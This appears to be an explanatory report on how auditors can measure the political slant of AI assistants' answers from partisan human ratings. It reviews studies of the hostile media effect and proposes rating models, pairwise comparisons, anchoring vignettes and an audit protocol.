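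The model was set up the same way for everyone, but the conversations differed because the stronger warning made people more argumentative. An assistant that has to answer more objections may write differently, perhaps more insistently, so some participants may have been reacting to answers that really did read as more hostile. To find out how much this mattered, researchers could ask people who had seen no warning to read the transcripts and rate ChatGPT's answers.

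The bias question was also about ChatGPT in general, not the conversation, and it came only minutes after the warning, so some people may have just repeated what they had read. That would make the result less interesting as psychology but just as much of a problem for an audit. If a survey names the product, a week of news about its owner's donations could change the ratings even if the model stayed the same.

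This experiment supports the prediction that people react to an assistant as a member of a political camp, at least once someone has told them which camp it belongs to. Most participants who saw no warning did not yet have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics. The warning's effect on persuasion was no larger among strong partisans than among weak ones, so excluding the most committed raters from a panel might not protect the panel from this kind of publicity. The experiment doesn't test the original hostile media effect, because ChatGPT was arguing for one side.

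### How much the wording matters

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested whether editing a text changes how biased it seems, which it would not if readers judged only the source. They took the ten opinion headlines and subheadings from MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel, that conservatives had found least trustworthy in a pre-test, and had OpenAI's o3-mini model edit them in two ways.

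In the first experiment, the model could only replace charged words with milder synonyms. For example, it changed "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" to "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate". Each of 176 conservatives read a random mixture of original and edited headlines. They rated the edited headlines 0.09 points less biased against conservatives on a scale from 0 to 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

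A separate group of 100 conservatives saw the two versions side by side and did notice a difference, rating the originals 63.1 for bias and the edited versions 59.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. Readers who see one answer at a time may therefore miss a slant in word choice, such as "living wage" versus "wage mandate", that they would notice in a comparison.

In the second experiment, the model could also change the framing. It now described the order as "viewed as permitting discrimination", presenting the columnist's accusation as somebody's opinion. Perceived bias against their own side fell by 0.34 points among 176 conservatives and hardly changed among 172 liberals. Both groups found the reframed headlines more trustworthy, conservatives by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale and liberals by 0.16.

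This is encouraging for using ratings to measure slant, because it shows that conservatives were responding partly to the text and not only to their own loyalties. But Feroz and Kunst had asked the model for "a conservative communication style" rather than a neutral one, and other conservatives who compared the versions thought a factual claim had changed in 38% of cases. The two parties also answered different bias questions, so the results don't show how far apart their ratings would have been on a single left-to-right scale.

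Emotional language may make balanced coverage look biased. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, used ChatGPT and Grok to rewrite news stories, and chose one about the US disaster agency, FEMA, for their experiment. The versions had either a neutral or an extreme tone, and presented either several perspectives or only one. Each of 180 Americans read one version. Readers of the article with several perspectives rated its bias at 4.80 out of 7 when the tone was neutral and 5.36 when it was extreme. The difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .056).

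Khatiwada and colleagues connect this to the hostile media effect, but their data can't support that because they didn't analyse the results by party or ask readers which side the article favoured. Readers of both parties might agree that an article full of outrage is unfair because they are reacting to the writing rather than to an opponent.

Their ratings are also hard to interpret. When written in a neutral tone, the article with only one perspective scored 5.02 for bias, barely more than the balanced one. Participants rated every version above 5 out of 7 for trustworthiness and around 5 for bias, which suggests that some of them tended to choose high numbers on any scale. The researchers discarded 115 of 225 sets of written comments for problems such as copied text and AI-generated replies, but kept the numerical ratings.

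When participants then learned that an AI had altered the article, their bias ratings didn't clearly change and their trust fell by about a quarter of a point. The drop may not be due to the disclosure, because the researchers showed them the original article at the same time. The paper's abstract reports that disclosure improved trust, which contradicts its results section.

In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) had six people rate 11 news articles and versions that GPT-4o had edited or written from scratch, with no labels showing which were which. When an original article was rated as leaning left or right, its AI versions were generally rated closer to the centre. Chance alone would produce some of this shift, because a text with an unusually extreme first rating tends to get a milder one the next time. Six raters are also too few to compare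 the parties.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies covered here showed Democrats and Republicans the same answers from an AI assistant after a pre-test had found those answers neutral. Jia and Liu came closest, but they used headlines rather than an assistant's answers. Huh and colleagues used a balanced article by a fictional AI reporter, and DiGiuseppe and Robison used live conversations in which ChatGPT argued for one side. Hall, Westwood and Grimmer collected blind ratings of 24 models from both parties, but they used the models' own answers, which may have been slanted.

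Assistants therefore probably produce some hostile media effect, but nobody yet knows how large it is. Krismer's pooled gap of 0.67 standard deviations comes mostly from news coverage, and results varied widely even there. An auditor who finds that Republicans and Democrats disagree about an assistant has no tested figure for how much of the disagreement comes from the raters' loyalties.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could write answers on topics such as photo ID and pre-test them on both parties, reporting each party's ratings separately so that opposite complaints don't cancel out. They would then show the same answers to new participants under randomly assigned labels, such as "ChatGPT", "Grok", "a political scientist" or no label, and ask which side each answer favoured. The unlabelled answers would show how far apart the parties' ratings are when readers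 have only the text, and the labelled ones would show how much each label widens or narrows that gap.

A study testing whether a label changes the gap between the parties' ratings would need a fairly large sample, because a change in a gap is harder to detect than a change in an average. Suppose the parties' average ratings are one point apart on the scale from −3 to +3, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each party, and a label halves that gap. If each person rates one answer, a study comparing two labels would need about 1,130 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Jia and Liu had 316 participants in the equivalent comparison, but each rated 15 headlines, which makes the averages more precise.

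## How can a rating be split into the answer's slant and the rater's viewpoint?

An auditor who has ratings from both parties can learn something from them by writing down what goes into each one. On the scale from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), a simple version is:

rating = s + c − h × p + error

- s is the answer's slant, relative to a standard that the auditor has stated.
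- c is the effect of the shared reference point, the place on the scale that raters of all sides treat as neutral. If everyone's idea of neutral is 0.7 points to the right of the stated standard, an answer that meets the standard looks 0.7 points too far left to everyone, and c is −0.7.
- h is the hostile effect, the number of points by which a partisan's rating moves toward the other side.
- p is the rater's party, −1 for a Democrat and +1 for a Republican.
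- error is whatever is peculiar to one rater on one occasion, such as a misread sentence. It averages out over many raters.

The hostile effect lowers a Republican's rating by h, toward "favours Democrats", and raises a Democrat's by h, so the gap between the parties is 2h. For example, if h is 0.8 and the reference point is in the centre, Republicans rate an answer with no slant −0.8 on average and Democrats rate it +0.8. Krismer's pooled estimate implied a gap of about one point on this scale, so a typical h would be about 0.5.

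The equation is crude because it combines different standards of fairness and different perceptions of the content in one number, and assumes that number is equally large for every partisan. But it is enough to show what an auditor can and can't conclude from a set of ratings.

### What the parties' averages can show

Suppose Republicans rate an answer −1.2 on average and Democrats rate it −0.2, so both groups think it leans left. If the hostile effect is equally strong in both parties, averaging the two ratings cancels it out, so s + c is −0.7. Half the gap between the ratings is h, which is 0.5.

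Assuming that h is equally strong in both parties is convenient but may be wrong. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans who saw no warning perceived more hostile bias than Democrats did, perhaps partly because their h was larger and not only because ChatGPT leaned left. After the warnings, the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps the warnings raised h more among Democrats, who had heard fewer such complaints before. The evidence for this is weak, since the parties' reactions to the stronger warning did not differ significantly (p = .40).

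An auditor can instead assume only that neither party's hostile effect is negative. Democrats then rate the answer at or above s + c, and Republicans rate it at or below s + c, so s + c must lie between −1.2 and −0.2. However strong the two effects are, the answer is to the left of the raters' shared reference point. When the averages are −0.8 and +0.8, s + c could be anywhere between them, so the direction is unknown. The bounds establish the direction only when both parties' average ratings are on the same side of zero.

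Even this assumption can fail, because people sometimes see a text as friendlier to their side than it is. One of the 46 effects in Krismer's set was clearly negative. If Democrats had an h of −0.4, their average of −0.2 would imply that s + c was +0.2, slightly to the right. Republicans would then need an h of 1.4 to produce their average of −1.2, which is large but possible.

The party averages also don't determine how much of s + c is slant. A total of −0.7 could come from an answer with a slant of −0.7 and a centred reference point, from a neutral answer and a reference point 0.7 points too far right, or from an answer that leans right by 0.3 and a c of −1.0. All three produce the same ratings. Adding raters or using a better statistical method doesn't help, because s and c appear only as a sum. The auditor has to decide what a neutral answer would look like, and there are several competing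 definitions.

If the auditor defines slant as the average perception in the population, c is part of the slant rather than an error. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition of truth for subjective qualities such as the toxicity of a comment. The paper also assumes that perceptions cluster around a single peak. If ratings in each party follow a bell curve, two equally large parties form separate peaks only when their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. The gap was 2.24 standard deviations among the Beirut study's partisans but only 0.67 in the typical experiment, so the assumption may be reasonable for most assistants' answers.

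### Who is in the sample

As in the earlier photo ID example, the average rating across all raters depends on the mix of parties. In the model, it equals s + c minus h times the difference between the Republican and Democratic shares of the sample. If Republicans rate the answer −1.2 on average and Democrats rate it −0.2, the overall average is −0.8 in a sample that is 60% Republican and −0.6 in one that is 60% Democratic. An assistant could therefore appear to have moved 0.2 points toward the centre between two audits when only the survey panel had changed.

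Reporting each party's average separately avoids this. Weighting the parties equally also fixes the proportions, but it leaves an error if their hostile effects differ. Suppose h is 0.2 for Democrats and 0.8 for Republicans. Then the true value of s + c is −0.4, but the equally weighted average is still −0.7.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 208,152 ratings of AI answers from 7,434 Americans. Pilot studies had attracted too many liberals, so the researchers aimed for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals. The liberal and moderate places filled within days. To get enough conservatives, the researchers reopened the survey to them alone and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00. Quotas can't guarantee that conservatives who take online surveys see bias the same way as those who don't.

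A rater's party can also be a poor guide to their position on an issue. Stray and colleagues asked each participant for their position on four of 20 issues, such as abortion, school vouchers and the death penalty, and most gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers. Positions on the death penalty and labour unions were largely unrelated to the main left–right divide.

If an auditor sorts raters by party instead of by their position on the issue, the estimate of h will be too small. Suppose 20% of each party takes the other party's side on photo ID, and people react according to their view of the issue rather than their party. The gap between the parties then shrinks to 60% of its true size, and an h of 0.5 would be estimated as 0.3. The midpoint is unaffected if crossovers are equally common in both parties. Stray and colleagues avoided the problem by grouping people by their own position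 on each issue.

### Comparing two answers

In a pairwise comparison, raters say which of two answers is more favourable to Republicans instead of scoring each answer separately. If someone would rate answer A at s(A) + c − h × p and answer B at s(B) + c − h × p, the difference between the ratings is s(A) − s(B). The reference point c and the hostile effect h × p cancel, as does anything else that affects both ratings equally, such as a habit of giving low scores.

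In Narimanzadeh and colleagues' account, a rater notices many features of a text, gives each one a weight and adds them up. The rater then turns the total into a label, for instance by calling a comment toxic if the total passes a personal threshold. Comparing two comments makes the threshold unnecessary, but the weights remain. If most raters give weight to something the researcher wants them to ignore, a comparison will still reflect it. In the researchers' simulations, comparisons usually classified items more accurately than majority votes on single items. They were also less likely to magnify a bias that the raters shared, though they did not remove it.

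Human coders have also ranked political texts more reliably by comparing pairs than by scoring each text directly, according to several studies cited by Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. In one of their datasets, collected by Carlson and Montgomery, online workers judged which of two campaign adverts was more negative. The 935 adverts form more than 430,000 possible pairs, but the workers compared only 9,489, so each advert appeared in about 20 comparisons. Comparisons may also catch subtler slants, as they did with Feroz and Kunst's reworded headlines.

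The price is that comparisons have no zero. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe the standard way to turn comparisons into scores, the Bradley–Terry model. Applied to slant, it gives each answer a score x, and the probability that a rater picks answer A as more favourable to Republicans is:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x(A) − x(B)))

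An answer that scores half a point higher than another is picked about 62% of the time. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so scores of −0.6 and −0.1 fit the data exactly as well as +0.1 and +0.6, even though the first pair means both answers lean left and the second means both lean right.

Two answers can tie when they lean left by the same amount, so letting raters declare a tie doesn't supply the missing zero. Ties are also hard to model. One older method assumes that raters declare a tie whenever two scores are closer than some fixed distance. Ameli and colleagues tested models with a single setting for ties on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and found that the predicted frequency of ties was off by more than 10%. Their own version lets the setting differ from pair to pair.

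Head-to-head comparisons can show that one assistant leans further left than another, but an auditor also needs a question with a midpoint to say that an assistant leans left. Hall, Westwood and Grimmer collected blind head-to-head ratings, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Stray and colleagues add that participants labelled whether an answer favoured Democrats or Republicans. Those labels indicate the direction of the slant, but they depend on the raters' shared reference point.

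Comparisons also go wrong when the hostile effect depends on the answer. Suppose two answers about photo ID are identical except that answer A includes the line about voter impersonation being very rare. Democrats see no difference in slant. Republicans object to the line, and their h is 0.8 for answer A and 0.3 for answer B, so they place A half a point further left. A panel with equal numbers of each party will place A a quarter of a point to the left of B. That may be right, since an unchallenged claim can tilt an answer. But we can't tell from the comparison whether the Republicans noticed a tilt that the Democrats missed or imagined one.

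Auditors can at least find the answers where this happens. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does something similar for AI systems that score hate speech. It uses a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate each rater's general severity. It then adds a term for each combination of a rater and a question in the scoring guide. A term above zero means the AI rater is more severe on that question than its general severity would predict. In an audit of slant, a term for each combination of party and answer would show which answers Democrats and Republicans disagree on more or less than usual. Auditors would still have to read those answers to find out why.

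Comparing answers to the same question is safest, because raters may treat a fairly conservative position as neutral on crime and a fairly liberal one as neutral on healthcare. If raters compare an answer about crime with one about healthcare, c no longer cancels.

### Hiding the source or planting a slant

Auditors can learn more by controlling what raters see, most simply by hiding the assistant's name or assigning names at random. If the parties' average ratings are 0.6 points apart for an unlabelled answer and 1.0 points apart for the same answer labelled "ChatGPT", the label has raised h from 0.3 to 0.5. A label can also shift both parties' ratings in the same direction, which changes the midpoint.

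This identifies the label's effect only if people can't guess the source of the unlabelled answers. It doesn't correct for partisans seeing neutral text itself as biased. Hiding the company also doesn't hide that an AI wrote the answer. Stray and colleagues told participants to imagine that "an AI" had given each reply, without saying which one. A language model later sorted the written comments from people who strongly disliked an assistant's ordinary answer, and classified 13% of those comments as expressing a general distrust of AI.

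Stray and colleagues also limited answers to 150 words and removed bold type and headings, so that people would react to the politics rather than the presentation. These edits have the added benefit of making assistants harder to recognise, but they also make the answers less like the ones users see.

A more informative design varies the slant by known amounts. An auditor could write an answer about photo ID with two arguments for each side, then produce versions with splits of 4–0, 3–1, 1–3 and 0–4. If both parties' ratings move by half a point with every step, half a point on the scale corresponds to one swapped argument. If Republicans' ratings move by 0.5 points per step and Democrats' by 0.2, the hostile effect depends on the content and a simple correction won't work.

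This design shows how strongly ratings respond to a change in the text. It assumes that replacing any one argument tilts the answer by the same amount, which could easily be false if one of the arguments is weak. The auditor also has to choose which version counts as neutral. The version with two arguments on each side is neutral only if equal space is the right standard.

The nearest real example is the experiment by Stray and colleagues. For each of 200 questions, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write one answer for each side, then combine the two into a balanced answer with equally long paragraphs. Participants rated these answers and the ordinary answers of five models. The table shows average approval of the GPT answers on a scale from 0 to 1, with participants grouped by their own position on each issue.

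| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | +0.26 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |

The answers with a known slant make the score easier to interpret. The ordinary answer's difference of −0.12 is about two-fifths of the way from the balanced answer to the one that argues only the liberal side. This assumes that approval falls steadily as slant increases, which nobody has checked because there were no answers with intermediate slants. The balanced answer counts as zero only because the researchers chose it as the reference point.

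Approval isn't a rating of slant, either, because people can dislike an answer for being vague or for mentioning the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that argued their own side. The equal scores for the balanced answer also don't rule out the hostile effect, since both sides could have seen it as hostile and marked it down by the same amount.

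Stray and colleagues also asked participants whether each answer was fair. On average, agreement was at most 2% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that argued only their own side. People apparently found a one-sided case for their own view about as fair as a balanced account. This is a good reason to ask people on both sides which side an answer favours.

Participants also rated the statement "This AI response is biased against my view". Someone who disagrees with the statement may think the answer is neutral or biased in their favour, so an auditor can't convert the rating to a position on the −3 to +3 scale. The statement also correlated least with the others, which Stray and colleagues attribute to its reversed wording.

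Slanted reference points can come from trained models instead of written instructions. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model on either liberal or conservative material. They gave these models and the two originals 105 test prompts, collected 105 answers to each prompt from each model, and used the slanted models to calibrate a left–right scale. This guarantees examples from both camps, but the distances between them are unknown, because nobody can say how far training on conservative material moves a model to the right. Another language model classified the answers, so the scale doesn't show how people would have rated them.

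### Swapping the sides

An auditor can also swap the party labels in an answer and show the two versions to different raters. Suppose a Republican and a Democratic senator have both taken speaking fees from an industry they regulate, and a user asks an assistant how serious this is. If the answer is harsher on the Republican, the edited version is harsher on the Democrat by the same amount, so the slant changes from s to −s while the reference point stays the same.

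Suppose Republicans rate the original −1.2 and Democrats rate it −0.2, as before, and they rate the swapped version −0.2 and +0.8, respectively. Each party rates the original one point lower than the swapped version. Half of that difference is the slant, so s is −0.5. The average of all four ratings is c, which is −0.2. Having raters score both versions separates s from c, which ratings of a single answer cannot do.

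It can do so because the auditor applies an outside standard: a neutral answer treats the same conduct the same way whoever is responsible. This standard works for the senators but works badly for photo ID, where swapping the parties would make a true description of who supports the laws false.

The method also works only if the hostile effect is the same for both versions. It probably isn't, because under the relative hostile media effect, the side a text disfavours should react more strongly. If h is 0.7 for the disfavoured side and 0.3 for the favoured side, a true slant of −0.5 appears to be −0.7. Republicans' and Democrats' ratings both give −0.7, so comparing the two groups doesn't reveal the error. With this kind of hostile effect, the estimate for an original that favours neither side is still zero, because its swapped version favours neither side too.

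### Raters without a side

People with no stake in the issue have a p of 0, which removes the hostile effect from the equation, so their ratings measure s + c. An auditor can also use these ratings to estimate each party's hostile effect separately. If neutral raters give −0.5 to the answer that Republicans rate −1.2 and Democrats rate −0.2, h is 0.7 for Republicans and 0.3 for Democrats.

Neutral raters aren't easy to find. Stray and colleagues found that people who called themselves moderates held positions across the whole political spectrum, so an auditor should select raters by their view of the issue rather than by a general label. People with no view on an issue may also know little about it and miss an important omission. Even truly neutral people share a reference point. Vallone's neutral students saw a lean against Israel, which could have come from the tape, from an off-centre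 idea of fair coverage, or from both.

### Reference texts that everyone rates

Survey researchers have a similar problem when people in different countries use the same scale differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) develops a remedy called anchoring vignettes. People rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several fictional people in situations the researchers describe. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in how they rate the fictional people reveal differences in how they use the scale.

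King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexicans did, although Mexicans had recently voted a ruling party out of office and the Chinese had never been able to. Respondents also rated how much say five fictional people had in vignettes about lacking clean drinking water. These people ranged from Alison, whose preferred candidate was about to win an election, to Moses, who couldn't vote and "suffers in silence". In China, 40% of respondents rated their own say below Moses's. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the vignettes, Mexicans ranked above the Chinese.

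For an audit of slant, the vignettes would be short reference texts. Suppose that, relative to the stated standard, one text has a slant of −1, another +1, and the assistant's answer −0.5. Suppose also that the raters' reference point gives a c of −0.2, and that h is 0.5 in both parties.

| Text | Democrats' average | Republicans' average |
|---|---|---|
| Left reference text | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Right reference text | +1.3 | +0.3 |
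| Assistant's answer | −0.2 | −1.2 |

In a simplified version of their method, King and colleagues place a rating y between two vignette ratings, z1 and z2:

position = (y − z1) ÷ (z2 − z1)

For Democrats, this is (−0.2 + 0.7) ÷ (1.3 + 0.7), or 0.25. For Republicans, it is (−1.2 + 1.7) ÷ (0.3 + 1.7), which is also 0.25. The parties' ratings were one point apart, but both place the answer a quarter of the way from the left text to the right one. The formula also corrects for cautious raters, because if someone halves every score, the halving cancels and the answer's position stays the same.

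This formula works best with party averages, because individual ratings contain error and the calculation is impossible for anyone who gives both reference texts the same score. King and colleagues also describe a version that records only whether a rating is below, equal to or above each vignette. That version assumes less, but it loses information when people give tied ratings or put the vignettes in an unexpected order. They also built a statistical model that allows for error in people's perceptions and needs only some respondents to rate the vignettes.

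The method makes two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that a person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the thing being measured. A Republican who rates an assistant's answer strictly has to rate the reference texts just as strictly. He may not do so if the answer is labeled as ChatGPT's and the reference texts are unlabeled.

The other assumption, called vignette equivalence, is that everyone perceives a vignette in the same way, apart from random error, even if they then choose different numbers to describe it. This is why vignettes can correct for different standards but not, in general, for different perceptions. A Republican who thinks a fair answer would give opponents of photo ID less space applies that standard to all three texts, so its effect cancels out. But suppose the line about impersonation, which appears only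 in the assistant's answer, makes that answer seem 0.6 points further left to Republicans. Their rating of it falls from −1.2 to −1.8, while their ratings of the reference texts stay the same. The formula treats this difference in perception as a difference in slant, so their corrected position for the answer becomes −0.05, just to the left of the left reference text, while the Democrats' is still 0.25.

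If the impersonation line were in a reference text instead, the correction could create a disagreement about an answer that both parties saw the same way. Perceptual differences cancel only when they shift every text's rating by the same amount. Selective categorisation makes that unlikely because its effect depends on which sentences a text contains.

King and colleagues thought their assumptions were reasonable partly because their vignettes described concrete behaviour. They were more doubtful about using politicians as fixed points, since a candidate who is "all things to all people" looks different to different voters. A paragraph about photo ID is probably more like that candidate than like the vignette about Moses's water supply, because raters with different politics may read it differently.

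Voters' perceptions of politicians are hard to measure partly because people use response scales differently, as Jessee (2020) notes in *Estimating Individuals’ Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning*. Aldrich–McKelvey scaling, a well-known method from 1977, corrects for this. But people's own views can also distort where they place politicians, which researchers call rationalization bias. In *Capturing Rationalization Bias and Differential Item Functioning*, Bølstad (2020) used simulations to show that correcting only for differences in scale use can give inaccurate results when this bias is present. His alternative method estimates the bias and the differences in scale use together. An audit of AI assistants would need a similar method if partisans disagreed about what the reference texts contained.

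In experiments from a telephone survey and an online survey, *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* found that merging the vignette and the self-assessment into one direct comparison made people's responses less consistent and less informative. This is a reason for caution about skipping the scale and just asking raters whether an answer is further left than a reference text. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the good results for pairwise comparisons of texts, because comparing yourself with a fictional person is a different task from comparing two paragraphs on one screen. Until someone tests direct comparison with political answers, it makes sense to collect separate ratings first and add a comparison at the end.

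### A complete protocol

An audit of one assistant's answers about photo ID could combine these designs as follows.

1. State the standard before collecting any answers, for example two equally strong arguments for each side and no disputed claim left unattributed. Write a balanced text that meets it, then a left and a right reference text that each replace one argument with one for the other side.
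2. Pre-test the three texts on supporters and opponents of photo ID. Ask them to mark each sentence as helping supporters, helping opponents or neither, and rewrite any sentence that the two sides classify differently. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* offers statistical methods for choosing among vignettes, which could help to pick the most useful texts.
3. Ask the assistant the same question several times and keep all the answers. Remove product names and formatting, and write the reference texts to a similar length.
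4. Ask potential raters for their views on photo ID at least a week earlier, so that the question doesn't put them in a partisan mood. Recruit equal numbers of supporters and opponents, and a smaller group with no opinion.
5. Show each rater the three written texts and one of the assistant's answers, one at a time and in random order. Keep each text on the screen while the rater scores it from −3 to +3. Don't name a source for any of them.
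6. Then show the assistant's answer beside the balanced text, in random positions, and ask which is more favourable to supporters of photo ID. This gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on how people use the scale.
7. Give a separate group of raters the same texts with the assistant's name on its answer, to measure what the name adds.

If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 220 supporters and 220 opponents would give each side's average rating a margin of error of 0.2 points. An audit of ten topics could estimate each side's average across those topics equally well with about 22 raters from each side per topic, but its estimates for single answers would be much less precise.

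The auditor should first check that both sides put the reference texts in the intended order and see similar distances between them. If they do, the auditor can subtract each side's rating of the balanced text from its rating of the assistant's answer. In the worked example, Democrats, who mostly oppose photo ID in this invented panel, would rate the balanced text +0.3, and Republicans would rate it −0.7. Both sides would then place the assistant's answer half a point to the left of the balanced text, which is halfway to the left reference text.

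The auditor should publish that figure with the texts, so that anyone who disagrees with the choice of zero can see what it was. The auditor should also publish the uncorrected averages for each side and the results from neutral raters. If the two sides still disagree after the correction, the auditor should report both positions instead of averaging them, and include the sentences that each side marked as hostile.

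## Both US parties rated most assistants as left-leaning. Does that show slant?

The main evidence that Americans of both parties see the same slant in AI assistants comes from a May 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies, removed the models' names and showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments.

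According to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Hall thinks political quizzes, a common way of testing models, don't mimic how people use the models. He and his colleagues tried to use questions a real user might ask, and added some that participants suggested. Topics included the death penalty, gun control, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, gives the wording of two questions. One offered a choice between enacting additional tariffs on foreign goods and not enacting them, and the other between significantly increasing the federal minimum wage and leaving it "at its current level".

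Grimmer describes the rating questions in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Raters said which of two answers was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. The article also reports results for two models, where negative scores indicate a lean toward Democrats.

| Model | Average score | Topics leaning left | Topics with no slant | Topics leaning right |
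|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | −0.17 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | 6 | 21 | 3 |

If each judgment counts as −1, 0 or +1, which would fit Grimmer's description, o3's score means that raters who thought its answers favoured Democrats outnumbered those who thought they favoured Republicans by 17 percentage points. That could happen if 17% saw a lean to the left and nobody else saw any slant, or if 45% saw a lean to the left and 28% a lean to the right. The score also doesn't measure how far an answer leaned, because a rater who saw a slight lean to the left and one who saw an extreme lean would both count as −1.

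"No slant" probably means that the average was too close to zero to distinguish from it. Each model received at least 250 judgments on each topic, which on such a scale gives a margin of error of up to about 0.1, so a small lean on one topic could easily go undetected.

Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. When the researchers combined each company's models, OpenAI's had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI came second, although xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased output. The averages for Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. These counts presumably include some very small leans, since two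 of the companies came out as neutral overall.

Hall reports a second round of ratings, from late summer 2025, in *AI's Political Architecture*. This time xAI's Grok had the most left-leaning score, and Gemini was the only major model that raters didn't place noticeably to the left. Republicans saw more left slant in every model than Democrats and independents did, but Democrats also saw left slant in three of the five.

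### What the parties' agreement rules out

Democrats as well as Republicans rated most of the models as left-leaning. The original hostile media effect can't produce that pattern from neutral answers. If party loyalty explained all the ratings, Democrats would have thought neutral answers favoured Republicans, just as the pro-Arab students in the Beirut study thought the news favoured Israel. The agreement between the parties is the best reason to take the study's result seriously.

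Democrats' party loyalty makes their ratings more persuasive, because the hostile media effect would have pushed those ratings to the right. Republicans' ratings probably exaggerate the lean, as the relative hostile media effect predicts for text that does lean left. An auditor who wants a cautious estimate should use the Democrats' average. The average of all raters, which most headlines used, is probably too large if Republicans react more strongly than Democrats.

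The second round looks like slightly weaker evidence of slant by this test. If Gemini was the only one of the five models with a neutral score, at least one of the other four leaned left in the overall average even though Democrats didn't rate it as left-leaning. That model's score may have come mostly from Republicans, in which case the hostile media effect could explain it.

Democrats as a group can be counted as perceiving a left lean even when most of them don't. Suppose that 25% of Democrats say an answer favours Democrats, 15% say it favours Republicans and 60% see no slant. If these responses are scored −1, +1 and 0 respectively, the average is −0.10. In a large enough sample, that counts as a perceived left lean.

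Raters had little reason to disagree about some answers. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and raters thought it leaned left. They rated one of Gemini's answers to the same question as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted.

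A Democrat and a Republican can agree on which side the Alibaba model took even if they have different ideas of fairness. For answers like this one, their agreement is good evidence of slant, in the plain sense of taking a side. It is weaker evidence when an answer presents both sides but emphasises one, because party loyalty then has more room to affect the rating. Many of the questions asked the model to choose between two options, which may have encouraged it to take a side openly.

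### Values and facts

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall worried about a different objection, that raters might be mistaking accurate information for political slant. They doubted this because their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't resolve, and because Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many of them.

The point about values is only partly right. The death penalty is mostly a question of values, but much of the argument about tariffs is over who pays them and how they affect jobs. The economic mistakes that DiGiuseppe and Robison asked ChatGPT to correct included two closely related beliefs, that trade deficits shrink factories and drive jobs away and that buying American-made products makes the country wealthier. An assistant that agreed with most academic economists on tariffs in 2025 would have contradicted a Republican president's main trade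 policy. Raters might well have thought its answer leaned left even if it had only reported expert opinion.

Agreement between the parties doesn't show slant, because both can see that a fact is convenient for Democrats. A Republican and a Democrat who read that tariffs raise prices may both call the answer left-leaning because it favours the Democratic position. Their agreement is evidence against the hostile media effect, but not against the objection the researchers were answering.

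Choosing topics that depend on values reduces the risk that raters will mistake facts for slant, but we would also expect the hostile media effect on these topics. Vallone and his colleagues needed an issue with fierce partisans to find their large effect, although Krismer's meta-analysis found no reliable link between the effect and people's involvement in an issue.

Hall told Harrison that he and his colleagues planned to test questions on which the facts are clear. He thought raters might see bias in an assistant simply because it sounded like someone just reciting facts.

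### Errors that both parties could share

Democrats and Republicans could also agree because they share a skewed idea of what is neutral. If raters treat the status quo as neutral, an answer that recommends raising the minimum wage will look slanted towards Democrats, while an equally opinionated answer that recommends leaving it alone will look moderate. On tariffs and school vouchers, where Republicans were the ones who wanted change, an assistant that opposed these policies would look neutral.

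The researchers could test whether attachment to the status quo explains the ratings by comparing topics on which Democrats want change with topics on which Republicans do. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation for o3, which looked left-leaning on 27 topics, unless nearly every question set a Democratic proposal against current policy. But people in both parties could share other ideas about what is normal, and counting topics won't reveal all of them.

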